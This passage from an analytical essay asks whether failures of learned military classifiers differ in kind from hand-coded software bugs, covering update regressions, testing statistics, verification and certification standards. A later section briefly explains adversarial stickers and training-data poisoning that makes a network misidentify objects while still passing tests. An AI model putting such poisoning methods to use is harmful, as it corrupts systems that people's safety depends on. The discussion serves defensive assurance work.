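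An army would face a similar problem if it added new types of vehicle to a classifier. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied updates that add new categories. In one update, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of the images in those categories went from right to wrong, so the update must have corrected about 9.4 percent. In another, the error rate on the original categories rose, and 9.15 percent of the images went from right to wrong. A special training method reduced that share to about 6 percent.

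Newer language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. The results below are for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of a Chinese model.

| Test | Change in accuracy | Old right answers | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
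| Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |

These percentages are shares of the old model's right answers, so they can't be compared directly with Yan and colleagues' figures, which are shares of all images. The second figure also probably overstates the damage, because some of the right answers that flipped were probably lucky guesses. The old model answered fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the flips were concentrated among answers in which it had low confidence.

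Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign to predict which answers would go wrong, but no single sign worked for every task and update. When they sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model, only one of the three cases they examined in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

Going back to the old version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 reversed 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, while returning to Llama 3 reversed 21.8 percent of the newer model's. A commander who withdraws a faulty update may therefore bring back mistakes that crews have stopped expecting.

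### Editing the weights and guarding the output

Engineers can try to avoid retraining by editing a few weights directly. Researchers have developed this mainly for language models, for example to change a single fact. One layer of a network multiplies a list of incoming numbers, x, by a table of weights, W. Suppose the misclassified jet produces the list k, and the engineer wants the layer to output v for it instead of Wk. A simple edit is

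new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With the new weights, the layer outputs exactly v for the jet. For any other input x, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by (k·x)/(k·k), which measures how much x overlaps with k. If k is (1, 0), the output for (0, 1) doesn't change, while the output for (0.8, 0.6) shifts by 80 percent of the correction.

This edit is more local than retraining, and an engineer can calculate its effect on that layer for any given input. But nobody knows which real aircraft will produce numbers similar to k. Some real missiles may too, and the edit would make the system less likely to recognise them. Later layers can also strengthen or cancel the change.

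A local repair is often safer outside the network. Engineers can write an ordinary rule that rejects the label "missile" whenever the battery has received a valid transponder reply from a friendly aircraft. The effect of this rule is easy to state because it removes one label from tracks that meet one condition and changes no other output.

After the crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers repaired part of the failure by changing the program around the classifier, though they had not traced the whole failure.

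Such safeguards only work if they have the information they need. The transponder rule wouldn't have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew received no reply from the aircraft's transponder. Safeguards can also reject a false missile detection more easily than they can detect a tank that the network missed, unless another sensor has picked up the tank.

### How far does a repair reach?

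People who see continuity between learned systems and ordinary software can reply that patches break ordinary software too. The Patriot is an example, if Skeel is right that an incomplete correction caused the failure at Dhahran. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term "regression", for an update that makes something worse, from software engineers.

The reply is correct but incomplete. The Patriot's programmers could read their code and still were not careful enough, and an engineer who changes one line in a program of 20 million lines may not foresee every effect. It would be wrong to compare a well-managed patch with a careless retraining and attribute the difference to learning.

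Learned systems and older software still differ in what an engineer can inspect after making a change. An engineer could have listed every instruction that used the Patriot's clock, checked whether each one called the old conversion or the new one, and found the omissions before the system went back into service. This would have been tedious in assembly language, but each check had a definite answer.

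After retraining a large network, an engineer can also compare the old and new versions, but this produces a long list of altered weights that doesn't show which aircraft are now labeled differently. The engineer can run both versions on every stored recording and count the labels that changed, but has to infer the effect on other recordings. Formal proofs could in principle cover whole ranges of inputs, and the National Academies note that researchers have proved properties of particular networks, but these methods have difficulty with large ones.

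Size explains part of this difference. For the classifier with three weights, an engineer can draw the old and new borders on a graph of speed and altitude, and every track that changes its label lies between them. A large network has a similar border, but it lies in a space with one dimension for every pixel, and nobody can draw it or describe the images on either side.

On the fourth test, therefore, both kinds of repair can have unwanted side effects, but engineers are more likely to find a code patch's side effects by inspection. If an army retrains a network to stop it from classifying one jet as a missile, it has to test the new version on everything the old one could recognise, including real missiles. It may have to do this before every update, even if the engineers added only a few training photographs.

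## Can testing show where a system will fail, and what do the rules require?

An armed force has to test a system again after patching or retraining it. When a test produces no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and is calculated the same way for hand-coded and learned systems.

Suppose a system fails on one trial in 1,000, and the trials are independent and resemble real use. Its chance of passing 100 trials without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Its chance of passing 3,000 is only 5 percent. A tester who sees 3,000 flawless trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, because a worse system would produce such a clean run at most one time in 20. For any failure probability p, the number of trials n has to satisfy

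(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. (The factor of 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) If the system fails once during testing, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials in total instead of about 3,000.

Testing a modest claim takes few trials. A buyer who wants a radar classifier to label at least 97 tracks in 100 correctly needs only 99 trials without an error. Rare and deadly mistakes are much harder to rule out. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate was lower than that, the Army would have needed 60,000 simulated sorties without a mistake, more than were actually flown in the first month of the war.

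The trials also have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames of drone video last less than two minutes and may all show the same lorry.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that people's lives depend on and that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. At that rate, the average wait for a failure when testing one copy would be more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years.

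They also considered whether engineers could remove bugs one by one and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

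They also calculated that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who wants to claim a million hours after testing for 1,000 must be almost certain of the million before the test starts. That belief needs a scientific basis other than the trials.

Buying several versions of a system from separate teams helps less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Their argument was about hand-coded programs, but it also applies to networks.

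According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Weapons seldom need to meet airliner standards. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because beating an enemy takes advanced technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that help avoid faults. But even a modest reliability figure depends on the chance of failure staying constant. Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that if it changes during a mission, testers have to try the system at each point in the mission. The Patriot's chance of failure rose the longer it ran. A battery would have passed 3,000 one-hour trials, with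 its range gate shifting by a few metres in each, although it would lose a Scud after running for 20 hours.

### Reading the code

Not all evidence about hand-coded software comes from trials. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how civil aviation collects other evidence. Engineers document the requirements, trace the software's behaviour to them, and show by testing that it satisfies each one. They also check how it handles broken equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data. A reviewer can use these records to look for requirements that no code implements, or code that no requirement explains.

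Engineers also measure how much of the program their tests run. The radar rule from the earlier example labels a track military if it is faster than 500 knots and lower than 10,000 feet. Two tests, one for each label, run both branches. For the most critical aviation software, regulators also require tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. For the radar rule, this takes three tracks: fast and low, fast and high, and slow and low.

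A program can pass all three tests and still contain the wrong rule. If the programmer typed 50,000 feet by mistake and the high track was at 60,000, the program would give the right label each time. A reviewer who compared the code with the requirement would notice the wrong number at once, so testing and code review complement each other.

A proof can cover cases that nobody tests. For example, the multiplication that gives the Patriot's clock error after 20 hours also gives an upper limit on the error at every earlier tick.

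Like Brian Cantwell Smith, Littlewood and Strigini warn that the model behind a proof may be wrong, and they add that people and proof software make mistakes. Even a perfect proof that the Patriot worked for the first few hours at each site would have been no help at Dhahran. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs already did so. Proofs have since covered larger programs, including seL4, an operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines, in 2009, but the software of a modern fighter is far larger.

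### What engineers can check in a network

These methods give little information about a network. One image usually runs almost every line of its code, so a coverage report could approach 100 percent after a single test and show nothing about the weights. Tracing the code to requirements also works poorly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard for machine learning, explains that engineers can trace ordinary source code to its intended function, but cannot directly trace a trained model's detailed design to a functional need.

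Engineers can partly replace these checks by setting requirements for the data, verifying small regions of the network's behaviour, and adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

A data requirement lists the conditions that the training and test images have to cover. Suppose an army wants a system to recognise 10 types of vehicle in 5 kinds of terrain, 4 kinds of weather and 3 levels of light, from 6 angles. That makes 3,600 combinations. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 for each combination, testers would need about 10.8 million labelled images, and the system would have to classify every one correctly. They could accept a weaker claim, or assume that results for some combinations carry over to others, though Shaya's 2026 results in new scenes give reason to doubt that assumption. The data requirement may also omit a condition that matters, such as how wet the grass is.

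Network verification comes closest to a proof. Engineers check whether any change below a certain size, such as 1 percent in the brightness of each pixel, could alter the label of a stored image. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on, so each unit resembles a branch in a program. As with Parnas's yes-or-no conditions, thirty units have about a billion combinations of states. Verification programs can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

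A faster method tracks only the range of values each unit can produce. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. Each can reach 1, so the method gives 2 as the upper limit of their sum. But the two units are never active together, so the sum never exceeds 1. If the sum were required to stay below 1.5, the network would comply, but this method could not prove it. In a network with many layers, the overestimates can accumulate until the result is useless.

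Even a successful proof covers only small changes to particular images. Most pixels change by far more than 1 percent when the same tank is in snow instead of on grass. Verification is more promising where people can state the rule they want. Nobody has such a rule for recognising a tank, but in collision avoidance, engineers might try to prove that a network never advises a pilot to turn towards a nearby aircraft.

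A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each new image with the training data and warns the crew if the image looks too different. Such a detector might catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar ones. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, then 10,000 images produce 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. About five warnings in six are false, and crews may learn to ignore them. The detection rate is also hard to measure, because testers can only try kinds of unfamiliarity they have thought of. A check on one known quantity, such as the radar angle in Shaya's experiments, is easier to test but covers only that quantity.

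*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, evaluated the available verification methods. It describes great potential for machine learning in flight control and collision avoidance, but also continuing uncertainty about how to use and certify it with confidence. None of these methods can yet check a large network as well as a careful reader can check a few hundred lines of code.

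### Why trials seldom resemble a war

The 3/p rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another, and did not even know how to measure how demanding an environment was. Their warning was about hand-coded software, but it anticipates much of what people now say about distribution shift.

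Armed forces also have to guess which war to prepare for. The Army went into Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, so a test based on that forecast would have included too few friendly aircraft. At a rate of one mistake per 20,000 friendly aircraft, a battery tested on 500 of them would have had a 97.5 percent chance of passing without a mistake. The software can also differ between the test and the war. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile-defence systems need vastly different settings for field tests and for real use.

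An enemy creates a more serious problem, because a failure rate estimated from tests is valid only if nobody chooses the inputs to cause a failure. A classifier may fail on one random image in 10,000, but an enemy who finds that image can use it every time. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites researchers who put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed-limit sign.

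The group also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy secretly alters the training data so that the system learns to misidentify certain objects. If testers take their test images from the same collection, the network will score well because its wrong answers will match the wrong labels. A saboteur could also put a malicious line into ordinary software, but a careful reviewer has some chance of finding it, whereas the effect of poisoned data is spread through the network's weights.

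Testers could get real inputs by running a new system in the field alongside the old one, without letting the new one control any weapons. This would work for both learned systems and older kinds of weapons software, though the enemy might still hold back a new tactic until after the test.

The third of the five tests is whether anyone can know the conditions of failure before use. Hand-coded software has an advantage here, though the advantage shrinks as a program grows. Armed forces have often failed to use it, as the Army did with the Patriot's 20-hour limit and its known tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles. For a large network, testers can measure how accuracy varies with the conditions on their list, but they currently have no dependable way to find a condition that nobody thought to include.

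### Do the rules put learned systems in a separate class?

The Pentagon's general safety standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. A standards catalogue lists the September 2023 version as current. The standard covers hazards from both hardware and software, and requires programmes to eliminate them where possible and reduce the rest. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who work in military procurement, says that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of this same process.

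Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of checking by how severe the consequences would be and how much control the software has over the hazard. A learned classifier and a hand-coded one with the same control over a launcher would start with the same required amount of checking.

Officials have been reviewing whether this is enough. Slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) outline steps towards a successor, MIL-STD-882F, starting with an analysis of gaps in the current text. A 2024 NDIA presentation shows that the Pentagon's chief AI office is represented in the joint working group responsible for the review.

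Parts of the Army already make some allowance for AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) outlines plans at the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The plans include adapted risk management methods and a separate effort to collect and curate the data that safety certification needs.

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. This definition applies regardless of how engineers produced the decision rules. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit it, but a neural network that only suggests targets to an analyst does not.

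The International Committee of the Red Cross also focuses on behaviour. Since 2021 it has recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A hand-coded weapon could fall under this ban, but the ban would probably cover large learned systems more often.

Civil aviation has gone furthest towards treating learned components as a separate class. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019 because the existing standards did not suit machine learning. Their draft introduces a "machine learning constituent", a component that contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. The old standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

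The draft standard covers only models that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze. Developers must assess what would happen if the function failed, and they cannot use the standard above assurance level C. That excludes the two highest levels, which are for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation cites the uncertainties of a new technology as the reason for this limit. Information security and human factors are left to separate work.

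SAE International and EUROCAE don't treat learned systems as entirely different, however. Their presentation says that "once deployed, an ML model is software" and is either correct or incorrect. It also equates machine learning safety with performance at set thresholds and accepted levels of error. These statements don't fit together easily, because a model that meets a 97 percent threshold is "correct" for certification but can still give the wrong answer three times in 100.

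The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European regulator is also moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI.

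Industry has a practical reason to want an agreed procedure for certifying learned components. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says that aviation is adopting machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. For these tasks, rejecting the learned component may leave a manufacturer with no hand-coded version to certify.

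A separate standard is good evidence that engineers need different methods to assess learned components, but weaker evidence that these components cause different kinds of accidents. Aviation also has separate standards for software and electronic hardware, though faults in both can contribute to the same crash.

### Five seconds, certificates and earlier feedback

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must react faster would be exempt. The group says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and Canadian research on identifying friendly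 forces.

A five-second minimum would not have helped in most of the earlier cases. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds. The group says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute, but on either account the minimum would probably have changed little. It might have mattered more in the F/A-18 case, where, by Hawley's account, the launcher fired without anyone deciding to shoot. However, the Patriot might well be exempt as a defensive system.

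The rule would also do little to slow an air campaign. At five seconds per target, one person could review the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran in 83 minutes. An operator may also see only the label that the software produced, unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road. The group accepts that besides time, operators need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. All of this applies equally to hand-coded systems.

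The group also proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract. Suppliers would have to demonstrate robustness, explainability and other qualities, and provide a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and unsuitable uses. A similar card for the Patriot could have noted that nobody had validated it for more than a few hours of continuous operation.

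The explainability requirement depends much more on whether learned systems differ in kind from older software. If engineers can eventually explain large networks, the requirement gives suppliers a reason to pay for the research. If they can't, Congress would have to choose between banning such networks from these uses and accepting explanations that nobody can check.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding recommends involving operators earlier and developing software in short cycles. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions relevant to safety came at the concept stage. He also quotes Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money.

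Involving operators early should also help with learned systems. Soldiers who expect to fight in snow can say so before engineers collect the images. Ding concedes that operators may not foresee every use, even when they are consulted well. He also expects resistance, because established contractors could lose work to competitors and senior procurement officials learned their jobs under the older method.

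Short release cycles are harder to reconcile with the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the system for a long time without failure. A team that releases a new version every two weeks cannot hold 30,000 live trials for each one. With a large network, the team has to rely mainly on replaying stored recordings, which makes frequent updates riskier.

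| Remedy | Does the case for it depend on a difference in kind? |
|---|---|
| Minimum time for a human decision | No |
| Earlier involvement of operators | No |
| Published limits on use | No |
| Records of training data | No, but they apply only to learned systems |
| Frequent updates | Partly, because reviewers cannot read what retraining changed |
| Proof of explainability before purchase | Largely |
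| Permanent ban on learned components in the most critical functions | Largely |

Regulators could raise aviation's present limit of level C if verification improves, so the limit does not settle whether failures of learned systems differ in kind from older software bugs. A permanent limit would make sense if no amount of work could provide the assurance that higher levels require.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, promotes reusing software to save effort and deliver new capabilities sooner. Reused code has a record of past performance, but that record is useful only if the new job resembles the old one, and it did not when the Patriot reused Safeguard's logic.

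The two sets of proposals also conflict, because a certificate issued before the contract describes a version that a successful short-cycle programme will soon replace. Congress could require suppliers to repeat the tests and update the card with each release. That would preserve some of the speed Ding wants, but the stored tests would need new recordings whenever the enemy, the terrain or the mission changed.
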